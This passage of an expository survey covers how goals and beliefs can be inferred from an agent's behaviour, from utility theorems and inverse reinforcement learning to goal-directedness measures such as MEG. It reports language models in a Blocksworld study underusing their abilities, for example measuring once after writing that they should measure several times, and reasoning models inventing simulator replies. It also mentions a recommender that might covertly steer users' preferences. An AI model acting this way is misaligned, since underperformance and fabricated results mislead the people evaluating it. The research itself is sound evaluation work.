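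Wentworth and Lorell offer some evidence that different minds share concepts. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have singled out most of the things a word might mean. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret, and researchers can sometimes merge parts of different networks. This evidence doesn't show that minds share these concepts because the concepts are natural latents. The networks also learned largely from data that people produced, which could explain much of the similarity by itself.

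In a 2023 critique of Wentworth's earlier work, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner argued that there had been few experiments and that no theorem supported important parts of the hypothesis, including the claim that different minds learn the same abstractions. The 2025 paper partly answers the objection about theorems by proving, with error bounds, that certain variables must translate. But it argues only informally that minds will come to use such variables. A system with limited capacity for passing on information might favour the smallest mediator, and a system with unreliable inputs might favour information that appears in many places. The paper doesn't test either idea, and its only numerical example is the coin.

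Condensation has met similar doubts. One reader of Demski's post questioned whether different kinds of AI system would organise information in the same way. The reply was that Eisenstat's theorem provides some evidence that they would, since it proves that this happens under certain conditions. The strength of that evidence depends on how often those conditions hold, which nobody has measured. Demski also reports that Eisenstat considers Wentworth's theory too objective because it suggests there is one correct way to represent the world. But Demski notes that Eisenstat's own theorem also implies a correct set of latent variables whenever its conditions hold.

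Kirchner has begun testing condensation with small language models, including GPT-2 small (2019). Using 50,000 short stretches of text, Kirchner extracted candidate concepts from a model's internal activity in three ways. The first was a *sparse autoencoder*, which describes the activity with many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The second was principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the activity varies most. The third used random directions as a control. Kirchner then tagged each concept with the word positions it correlated with and calculated the condensation score.

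On artificial data with seven known concepts, the sparse autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between the score for storing each word separately and the best possible score. It also did best on the opening words of children's stories, where its top feature responded to "once upon a time there was a". Principal component analysis did better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder split this one concept into many yes-or-no features.

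On random 12-word stretches of text from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing each word separately. Kirchner attributes this to random stretches having no concepts tied to fixed word positions, and suggests that tagging parts of sentences instead might work better. This is plausible, but it means the score depends heavily on how the experimenter divides up the data, and neither theory provides a method for choosing the division.

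None of these experiments tests whether two good condensations agree. Kirchner suggests training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether they find the same concepts with the same tags, but has not yet reported trying it.

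## Inferring a goal from choices

In most of the theorems so far, an outsider knows the agent's goals and works out what the environment is like. The reverse problem is to infer the goal from the agent's choices. Decision theorists studied this problem long before anyone trained agents by reward, and their results show how much the inferred goal depends on one's assumptions.

### From preferences to utilities

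Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from an agent's preferences among lotteries with known probabilities. Levine explains its four axioms. Completeness means the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity rules out cyclic preferences. Continuity rules out preference reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change which the agent prefers.

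For example, suppose a customer prefers a hot pizza to a cold one and a cold one to none. Give the hot pizza a utility of 1 and no pizza a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of a hot pizza (and otherwise none) is as good as a cold one for certain. If that chance is 60%, the cold pizza has a utility of 0.6. By independence, we can replace a cold pizza in any lottery with a 60% chance of a hot one. An even chance of a cold pizza or none is therefore equivalent to a 30% chance of a hot one. Every lottery reduces to a single chance of a hot pizza, which is its expected utility, and the customer prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so au + b represents the same preferences as the utility function u for any positive a.

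Savage's theorem does not require known probabilities. The agent ranks acts, whose outcomes depend on facts it may be unsure of. If it would rather win a prize when the corridor's right motor works than when the left one does, it considers the right motor more reliable. Under the sure-thing principle, the best known of Savage's axioms, if two acts have the same outcome whenever it rains, the preference between them must not depend on what that outcome is. Together, the axioms determine a unique set of probabilities and a utility function that is unique up to scale. Richens and colleagues point out that the axioms require a ranking of every possible act, whereas a policy reveals only the agent's favourite.

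The usual argument for such axioms is the *money pump*. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to swap any option for one it prefers. Starting with A, it pays to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It now has A again and is three pence poorer. Levine suggests that competition may select against agents that others can exploit in this way.

The main reply is that the agent loses money only if someone offers it these trades and it accepts each one without considering where they lead. An agent that looked ahead could refuse the first trade and keep its cyclic preferences.

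Another problem with the argument for completeness is that an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising a single utility function. Suppose a committee of two accepts a swap only if both members prefer it. Nobody can pump money out of this committee, because every swap leaves both members better off. Yet it might refuse to exchange A for B plus a penny and also refuse to exchange B for A plus a penny. No single utility function that values money fits both refusals. Richens and colleagues also note that most current AI systems violate the axioms.

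### Every policy maximises something

We may learn nothing about an agent from the fact that it maximises expected utility, because any policy that doesn't randomise does so for some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every complete history in which the agent's actions match the policy, and 0 to every other history. Even a policy of driving into a wall forever is optimal under a function like this. A useful criterion for having a goal must therefore restrict which utility functions count.

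The uniformly random policy, which chooses every move by a fair coin toss, is a good test case. It can be optimal only if all moves are equally good at every point, and in that case every other policy is optimal too. A utility function that fits the coin-tosser fits all other agents equally well and so explains none of them. A sensible criterion should find no goal here. (Numerical measures of goal-directedness, which the next section covers, have to pass the same test.)

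Defenders of the utility approach reply that consistent choice is informative when the set of outcomes is limited. Suppose the corridor's motors are equally reliable and rewards depend only on the agent's position. An agent that always moves left chooses 0 over −1 when it is at −2, −1 over 1 when it is at 0, and 1 over 0 when it is at 2. These preferences form a cycle, so under any reward of this kind, "always left" can at best tie with another policy.

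Of the corridor's 32 policies that depend only on position, eight contain such a cycle. Each of the other 24 is the unique best policy for some reward. The absence of a cycle is weak evidence of a goal here, since a policy chosen by coin tosses would avoid one three times out of four. The test becomes much stronger with more comparisons. If someone tossed a coin to choose between every pair of ten outcomes, the chance of avoiding a cycle would be about one in ten million.

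The observer still has to decide what counts as an outcome. If rewards can also depend on moves, a reward of one point for every left move makes "always left" the best policy after all.

### Which rewards explain a walk to the middle

*Inverse reinforcement learning* tries to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour in a known environment. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. As Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result, a policy π is optimal for state rewards R exactly when, for every action a,

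(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

P_π is the table of transition probabilities under the policy, P_a is the table for taking action a in every state, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the policy, so the inequality means that switching to a for one step never helps.

Consider Cifuentes's policy of walking back to the middle of the corridor from any position. The obvious guess is that the agent gets a reward for being at 0. But an agent with that reward would take the quicker exits from −2 and 2. If the motors are equally reliable and mirrored positions earn the same, the condition reduces to

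R(side) ≥ R(middle) ≥ R(end),

where the sides are −1 and 1. An agent at an end passes up the middle for a side, and an agent at a side chooses the middle over an end. (From 0, either move will do.) The agent may therefore dislike the ends or like the sides, or it may not care where it is, since a constant reward also meets the condition.

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so no amount of observation can rule it out. Adding a constant to a reward function or multiplying it by a positive number does not change which policies are optimal. Amin and Singh regard this second ambiguity as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents.

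*Potential shaping*, which Ng and co-authors introduced in 1999, is less obvious. It assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward for moving from s to s′ to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Let γ be 0.9 and let the potential be 10 in the middle and 5 at the sides. The agent gets a bonus of 4 for moving from a side to the middle and loses 5.5 when it moves back. Whatever the agent does, the discounted bonuses and losses over its whole future add up to minus the potential of its starting state, so we can't tell from its choices whether it receives them.

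### What other evidence adds

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly what remains ambiguous about the reward given unlimited data of several kinds. Knowing all the optimal actions leaves the most ambiguity, because for any assignment of values to the states, some reward function produces those values and makes the same actions optimal.

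An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more about its goal than an optimal agent, provided the observer knows how the probability of a mistake depends on the reward it loses. Suppose the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to e^A, where A is the action's value minus the value of the best action. If it picks the worse of two moves 27% of the time, that move is one point worse, and if it does so 12% of the time, two points worse. An optimal agent would never pick the worse move, so the observer couldn't infer the size of the difference from its choices. Even when an agent errs in this way, the observer can't distinguish between rewards that differ only by potential shaping and changes that leave the average reward for each action the same.

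Skalse and colleagues also connect their results to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Someone who knew all the agent's preferences among lotteries over possible histories could determine its rewards, except for their scale, a restricted form of shaping, and the rewards for transitions that never occur.

Whether the remaining ambiguity matters depends on the purpose. If the observer only wants to compute an optimal policy for the same environment, any reward with the same optimal policies will do. But the ambiguity can matter in a new environment. Suppose a right move from 0 succeeds with probability 0.8 and earns one point on average. The agent might get one point whatever happens, or five points for a failure and nothing for a success. If the motor weakens and the probability of success falls to 0.3, the average stays at one point in the first case but rises to 3.5 in the second. Skalse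 and colleagues prove that wherever the transition probabilities change, the inferred average reward could take any value, even if the observer knows the agent's Q-values (its estimates of how much each action is worth).

That result relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Amin and Singh allow rewards to depend only on the present state. They find that, for any reward that isn't constant, watching the agent in several environments removes all but the superficial ambiguity. Their method resembles the pizza lottery. Suppose an agent's rewards are 0 at the ends, 0.3 in the middle and 1 at the sides. The experimenter rebuilds the corridor so that one button keeps the agent in the middle forever, and the other sends it permanently to an end with probability α or to a side with probability 1 − α. The agent prefers the gamble until α reaches 0.7, which reveals that the reward in the middle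 is 0.3.

Each experiment can halve the uncertainty for every state at once, so the number of experiments needed grows only as log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. But the experimenter must be able to change the transitions between states at will, and the agent must act optimally in every experiment.

Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth ten points and five others were worth one point each. With a single maze, even the best of many attempts to infer the rewards was off by more than five points on at least one square. Inference worked well when the experimenter chose a series of mazes to rule out as many of the remaining candidate rewards as possible.

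### Separating goals from mistakes

All these methods assume something about how well the agent plans. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy, and any reward function is compatible with it, because some planner turns that reward function into that policy.

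The agent that walks to the middle could dislike the ends and plan well. It could want to be in the middle but overlook the exits. Or it could want to be at the ends but always choose the worst possible move. Testing the agent in more environments might reveal that it overlooks exits, but would not reveal that it always chooses the worst move, because its behaviour would match the good planner's everywhere.

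Choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's policy may not reveal its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward. Any explanation contains enough information to reconstruct the policy, so none can be much simpler than the policy itself. But some useless explanations are almost as simple as the policy. In one, the planner ignores rewards and follows the policy. In another, the agent earns a point whenever it does what the policy prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.

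A realistic account of someone's wishes and biases should be longer than these, since it also has to specify which of their actions were mistakes. Reversing both the reward and the planner barely changes the length, so simplicity also doesn't rule out an agent that always does the opposite of what it wants. This argument isn't fully rigorous because program lengths depend on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann claim it only for "reasonable" languages.

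"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) concludes that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions", which observation alone can't supply. People evidently share some of these assumptions, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational. One is that agents tend to bring about what they want. This assumption is hard to do without, but it isn't enough to distinguish a strange goal from an ordinary mistake. For trained agents, the training reward is an obvious guide to the goal, though other rewards can match it throughout training and diverge later.

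### Recovering what the agent believes

If the outsider sets the goals, only the agent's beliefs and its planning remain unknown. Richens and colleagues use this in a variant of their theorem that recovers the agent's subjective model instead of the true transition probabilities. The variant assumes that the agent is competent by its own beliefs, rather than in the real environment. For every goal up to some depth, the agent's chance of success according to its own model must be within a fraction δ of the best that the model allows. The procedure and the error bound stay the same.

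Suppose p_R is 0.7 but the agent believes it is 0.9. When the agent bets on ten attempts to move right, it prefers "more than k" up to k = 8 and "at most k" from k = 9, so the outsider's estimate is 9/10. Under the original assumption, the outsider would wrongly conclude that the right motor succeeds about 90% of the time, whereas the new assumption would lead them to the correct conclusion that the agent believes it does.

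This requires much less of the agent than Savage's axioms. The agent needs only a policy, not a ranking of every act, and it can plan imperfectly, but it has to be consistent. If an agent's table of bets came from coin tosses, its ten answers for k = 0 to 9 would have only about a 1% chance of fitting any value of p_R exactly. However, the variant assumes that the agent has a model, so consistent answers by themselves support only an as-if attribution of beliefs.

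### Predicting the agent in a new situation

One practical reason to attribute beliefs and goals to an agent is to predict its behaviour. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how accurate such predictions can be under favourable conditions. They assume that the observer knows the agent's utility and has unlimited data on every decision and its results in one environment. The agent maximises expected utility according to a causal model that correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in that environment. They call such an agent *grounded*, though its model may still be wrong about other environments.

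In the main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Forty per cent of patients have a certain blood pressure reading. Among them, everyone recovers with treatment 1 and half recover with treatment 0. Among the others, a third recover whichever treatment they get. Doctors then want to use the system for patients taking a second drug that forces their blood pressure to that reading. Which treatment will the system choose?

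The observer can't tell which treatment the system would choose. The 40% who would have had this blood pressure reading anyway contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the advantage of treatment 1. The observer has never seen how the other 60% respond when a drug changes their blood pressure, so as far as the observer knows, the system might believe that they add anything from −0.6 to 0.6. The system might therefore believe that the total advantage of treatment 1 is anything from −0.4 to 0.8. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit all the data but lead to opposite choices.

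The observer could rule out a treatment if the known difference outweighed the unknown part. If 80% of patients had the reading naturally, with the same recovery rates, the known advantage of treatment 1 would be 0.4 and the remaining 20% could change it by at most 0.2, so the system would certainly choose treatment 1. Bellot and colleagues prove a general version of this test and show that data from further environments narrow the range. But if the system learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. The satnav trained only on ordinary days had the same problem, because two causal networks fitted its data but recommended different roads.

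Judgements about fairness are even harder to infer. One standard definition calls a decision fair if the person would have fared equally well had they belonged to a different group. Whatever the system does, it could believe that its decisions meet this condition exactly, so its behaviour can never show that it "intends" to be unfair. Its behaviour also can't show that it believes its decisions are close to fair.

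Relaxing the favourable conditions widens the ranges. If the system's beliefs about the original environment may be wrong by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the estimated range for the advantage of treatment 1 grows from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88]. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system that pursues its own notion of health instead of the recorded one. If at least 90% of the patients who recover by the recorded measure also count as healthy by the system's own, the range is [−0.64, 0.82]. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the range is [−1, 1], and the data cannot be used to predict which treatment the system will choose.

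## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Bellot and colleagues assume that a system has a goal and ask how well an observer can predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, holds that we are justified in attributing beliefs and goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. He calls this way of making predictions the *intentional stance*. The *physical stance* instead relies on the laws of physics and what the system is made of. Attributing a goal can improve predictions a lot or a little, so Dennett's view suggests a measure of *goal-directedness*, the degree to which the pursuit of a given objective explains a system's behaviour.

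Such a measure could also make the term "agent" more precise. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find that the term has no standard definition. For example, OpenAI emphasises completing tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasises language models that direct their own processes and tool use. Lassiter and Bent treat goal-directed behaviour as one of five dimensions on which systems can be more or less like agents.

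### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's two stances into competing statistical hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs. An *agent* chooses its outputs to maximise some utility function, with occasional mistakes. There are many possible devices and many possible goals, so the observer averages over them. Let M_d be the average probability that the devices give to the observed behaviour, and M_g the average probability that the agents give to it. If the observer initially considers the two hypotheses equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

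P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

A falling stone is better described as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than a list of its weights.

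Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a simulated object moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices they considered respond only to their last move and whatever is directly in front of them. The agents head for one of the balloons. These are the odds for some of the paths:

| Behaviour | Better hypothesis | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | 290 million to 1 |
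| Going straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaching a distant balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path is stronger evidence of a goal than the direct one because the balloon it leads to is hard to reach, and such simple devices would be unlikely to get there. Neither hypothesis predicts random moves well, and "device" is chosen for them only because there is no third option.

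The odds depend heavily on which devices the observer allows. If a device can be any computer program, it can contain a planner and a goal, so every agent is also a device. Its description as a device is then longer than its description as an agent by at most the length of the planner, which limits how strongly any behaviour can favour "agent". Orseau and colleagues consider penalising slow programs, which would count heavily against devices that contain planners. But their comparison doesn't penalise agents for the time they spend planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These penalties have no obviously correct size, which is one reason they call their definition relative.

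### How much a goal helps to predict decisions

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). MEG measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's decisions if we assume it is pursuing a given utility function U.

This requires a model of how a system pursuing U would behave. Assuming perfect play would be too strict, since a clumsy agent can still have a goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of expected utility that a policy could achieve, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. Choosing the most random policy avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its level of success. In a controlled Markov process, these policies are *soft-optimal*, meaning that

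π_β(a | s) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, adjusted for the fact that later choices will be random in the same way. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. It chooses at random when β is zero and always picks a best action as β goes to infinity. If m actions are available at each decision, the score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/m) ) ],

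where the sum runs over all the decisions.

For example, suppose a mouse can smell whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and goes towards it 90% of the time. Let U be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. A soft-optimal mouse goes the right way with probability e^β/(e^β + e^−β). The best prediction sets this to 0.9, which makes β about 1.1. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then

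0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47 bits.

Guessing at random would give −1 bit, so the score is 0.53 bits. A mouse that went the right way 80% of the time would score 0.28 bits, and one that always did would score 1 bit. A mouse that tossed a coin would score zero for every utility function, so MEG meets the requirement that random behaviour should not count as goal-directed.

With only one kind of decision, the score measures only consistency. With several, it also depends on whether the mouse makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Suppose the mouse faces two kinds of choice, one with four times as much to gain as the other, and chooses correctly 90% of the time in both. A single β can't fit both error rates, because a soft-optimal mouse would make fewer mistakes when the prize is larger. The average score falls to about 0.42 bits per choice.

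Adding a constant to the utility function U doesn't change the score, and neither does doubling U, which only halves the best β. A mouse that always runs *away* from the cheese also scores 1 bit, because MEG measures how unlikely it is that the mouse's results are an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead. Because MEG depends only on the policy, a lookup table scores the same as a planner that makes the same choices. A high score therefore supports describing the system as if it had a goal, but doesn't show that anything inside the system represents that goal.

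### What the measure needs as input

To calculate MEG, an evaluator has to specify which events count as the system's decisions and what the alternatives were. They also need the policy or a sample of its choices, a utility function, and the ability to run other policies in the same environment. A record of past behaviour isn't enough, because the evaluator also has to work out what a soft-optimal agent would have done.

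If the utility function is unknown, the evaluator chooses a set of candidates and takes the highest score among them. The candidates might be all functions of certain *target variables*, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese. For larger problems, MacDermott and colleagues represent the utility with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best candidate, so it gives only a lower bound on the highest score.

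The target variables must leave out the system's own actions. Otherwise any policy that doesn't randomise would get the maximum score, including the corridor agent's policy of always moving left. For the same reason, measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would tell us little.

MEG also can't always separate means from ends. If the mouse's decisions affect the cheese only through the mouse's position, the mouse must score at least as high for some utility function over its position as for one over the cheese. More generally, an agent with a goal for next week will also appear to have one for tomorrow. This makes it easier to detect that an agent has a long-term goal, but harder to tell what that goal is.

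MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of 40 squares where wind can blow the agent towards a cliff. In one of their two experiments, they tested optimal policies for goals of different sizes. With one goal square, the score for the true reward was 37.8 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). It fell to 16.8 with three goal squares, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when more policies succeed, though it rose slightly to 18.9 with four. With a fitted utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36 throughout. The policies always headed for the nearest goal squares, so they looked like the pursuit of a narrower and more difficult goal. (With one goal square, the fitted utility scored 34.3, less than the true reward, so the search had evidently missed the best candidate.)

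They also tested policies that acted at random some of the time. With 10% random actions, the score was only 2.4 nats for the true reward but 26.1 for a fitted utility. This is probably because random mistakes, like the second mouse's, happen regardless of the stakes, and mistakes beside a cliff are serious. A fitted utility can predict the same mistakes better by giving the cliff a smaller penalty. A system that is plainly heading for its intended goal can therefore score low for that goal because its mistakes aren't the kind a soft-optimal agent would make.

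The score also depends on which situations the system encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move could lead the system into different parts of the environment and so receive very different scores.

### Adapting to changes and compressing behaviour

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Suppose an experimenter swaps the effects of the mouse's movements, so that going left takes it right. The mouse is an agent under this definition if it would then change which way it goes.

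A thermostat fails this test. Levine imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater, so that it cools the room further whenever the temperature drops. Richens and Everitt's satnav passes because they define it as a function that returns a policy for each change to the traffic. Kenton and colleagues also derive an algorithm that uses changes like these to discover which parts of a system are agents.

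MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, object that its algorithm needs someone to label some variables as *mechanisms*, which determine how the other variables behave. One can draw the mouse's situation with or without these labels, but the algorithm finds an agent only when they are present. The algorithm also gives a yes-or-no answer, though goal-directedness seems more naturally a matter of degree. They concede that the earlier definition has an advantage, because MEG describes behaviour only in the conditions tested, and a goal that predicts behaviour there may fail to predict it elsewhere. They suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might fix this.

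Kenton and colleagues' definition also leaves open how long a system has to adapt. A trained network with fixed weights might behave the same way if someone swapped the effects of its actions, but retraining it after the swap would produce a different policy. Whether it is an agent then depends on whether one counts training as part of the system.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy has proposed a definition that starts with a goal and a set of beliefs about the environment. It takes the length of the shortest program that would do at least as well as the system, and subtracts the length of the shortest description of the goal and beliefs. The system is goal-directed to the extent that some choice of goal and beliefs makes this difference large, which means that the goal is simple to describe but only a complex program could do as well at it.

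This definition excludes the made-up goal of doing whatever the policy does, because describing that goal takes about as long as describing the policy. It also excludes the stone, since a very short program can fall as well as a stone does. But the definition must limit how long programs can run. Otherwise, a program that tries every possible plan and picks the best would be only slightly longer than the description of the goal and beliefs, and no system would score more than the length of a simple planner. Orseau and colleagues' comparison has the same difficulty with planners. Nobody can find the shortest adequate program for a realistic system, so for now the definition is useful mainly in theory.

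### Do language models make full use of their abilities?

One mouse might find the cheese 90% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell and can do no better. Another might be able to find it every time but not always bother. MEG gives both the same score. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, want to tell such cases apart, so they define goal-directedness as

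GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀),

where R is the system's average performance, R₀ is the performance of random actions and R_c is the best performance that the system's capabilities allow. The first mouse scores (0.9 − 0.5)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1, and the second (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

They tested language models in Blocksworld, a text-based simulation in which the model types commands to measure and stack blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. There were four main tasks:

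- *Information gathering*: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The model doesn't know the heights, and its measurements are typically off by about 10%, but it can take as many as it likes.
- *Cognitive effort*: given the heights, say how to divide all the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- *Plan and execute*: build those two towers, although 20% of actions go wrong at random and 20% of updates include an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.
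- *Combined*: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate R_c, Everitt and colleagues tested each skill separately. For instance, they asked the model to measure the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated how tall a tower the model would build if it chose blocks using measurements with errors of that size. With five blocks, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the tallest pair 17.5 cm. If the simulated towers averaged 17.4 cm but the model's actual towers averaged 16.8 cm, its score would be (16.8 − 15)/(17.4 − 15) = 0.75.

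They ran eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to 1. They seemed to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks, but the difference was within the margin of error.

The models often took too few measurements. All of them measured each block fewer times when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once before moving on.

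The goal-directedness scores differed from plain task performance. No model planned and executed perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very high because they did about as well on the full task as their separate skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building towers as instructed but did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and this order broadly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, except for the Gemini models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance somewhat but didn't close the gap.

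Long conversations can also make language models less accurate. To check whether this explained the results, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the separate steps one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so conversation length didn't fully explain the results.

A more basic problem is that R_c is based on what a model does on small tasks, which may be less than what it can do. A model that was equally careless on large and small tasks would look less capable, and could score 1. The researchers assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness. Their results support this for the models that measured less carefully in larger tasks, but can't reveal carelessness that is the same on tasks of every size. The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that has learned in training to keep its answers short might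 take few measurements because it is pursuing that goal instead.

These results are good evidence that capability and goal-directedness don't always go together. But they are a poor guide to current systems, because all eight models are now old and the researchers had to leave out reasoning models, which often invented the simulation's replies.

### Is there an objective answer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Three of their examples alter the story of the mouse. One removes the cheese, another replaces the mouse with a stone, and the third replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. In each case, random behaviour is as good as any other. They conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes every agent goal-directed towards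 anything it can't influence.

This isn't a serious problem for MEG. If all policies achieve the same utility, the only soft-optimal policy is the random one, so the score is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this for the case where the cheese is missing, but object that zero is then also the maximum, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. That is harmless if we read the score as an amount of evidence, because a mouse's choices are no evidence that it wants cheese when they don't affect whether it gets any.

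Their fourth example has two mice competing for the same cheese. The first mouse's best move depends on what the second will do, which depends on what the second expects the first to do. The diagrams behind MEG don't allow loops like this, and the game-theoretic methods that do allow them quickly become impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. An evaluator could treat the second mouse's policy as a fixed part of the environment, as Ceriscioli and Mohan do with other agents, but the first mouse's score would then hold only while the second kept to that policy.

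Their objection about how precisely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to some cheese might want cheese, or that particular piece, or just to stop being hungry. If the grid has only contained cheddar, "get cheese" and "get cheddar" predict the same choices and receive the same score. Offering the mouse Brie would separate these two goals, but some finer distinction would always remain untested, such as the one between "get cheese" and "get cheese today".

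Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a system would show how goal-directed it is, since different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a classifier could not identify a network's task from its weights better than chance. This is weak evidence, because a method that examined the networks' activity or behaviour might have succeeded. They recommend studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations of several agents.

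*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) makes a related argument that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, which includes where one draws the boundary between the system and its surroundings. Suppose the mouse always tries to go towards the cheese, but slips 10% of the time and goes the other way. If the boundary surrounds the whole mouse, its decision is which way it goes, and its score is 0.53 bits. If the boundary surrounds only its brain, its decision is which way it *tries* to go, and slipping is part of the environment, so the same mouse scores 1 bit.

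Once an evaluator has stated the boundary, the available actions, the environment and the utility function, the score depends only on what the system does. This means the score isn't arbitrary, even though it depends on the evaluator's choices. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can measure it and find out that they were wrong. The score also implies predictions that could fail. If the whole mouse scores 0.53 bits, someone using the soft-optimal model could encode its next 1,000 choices in about 470 bits, instead of the 1,000 needed without it. If the encoding took 900 bits, either the original estimate was wrong or the mouse's behaviour had changed.

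Rajcic and Søgaard would not necessarily disagree, since they accept that the measures can be useful tools if researchers make their assumptions clear and apply the measures in suitable settings. But they deny that a score reveals an underlying property of the system, independent of how someone chose to model it. Dennett's view doesn't require such a property, because it justifies attributing goals to a system by how well doing so predicts its behaviour.

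In safety evaluations, the choice of variables is the more pressing problem. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences. An evaluator who doesn't know which preferences the recommender favours could still test for this by considering every utility function that depends on the users' preferences. But a low score would be reassuring only about those preferences, because the recommender could still be strongly goal-directed towards something the evaluator hadn't thought to measure.

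## Finding models and planning inside trained networks

Maximum entropy goal-directedness gives a planner and a lookup table the same score if they make the same choices. The *agent-structure problem* is the question of whether a system that behaves like an agent must also be built like one. Scott Garrabrant raised it in 2019 on the forum LessWrong. According to LessWrong's index page *Agent-Structure Problem*, this structure usually involves some search procedure.

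In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) says a solution would have to prove that if a system robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states, then it very probably contains a world model and a search process. This probability should approach 1 for larger or more strongly optimised systems.

Wentworth defines a search process as something that takes in a goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that does well on it. It does not have to list every possible action, but the rest of the system must interact with it only by passing goals in and getting plans out, which makes it a distinct part of the system. The world model must also be a separate part, which takes in observations and responds to queries from the search process. This definition of a world model is stricter than the one used so far, which requires only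 accurate transition probabilities.

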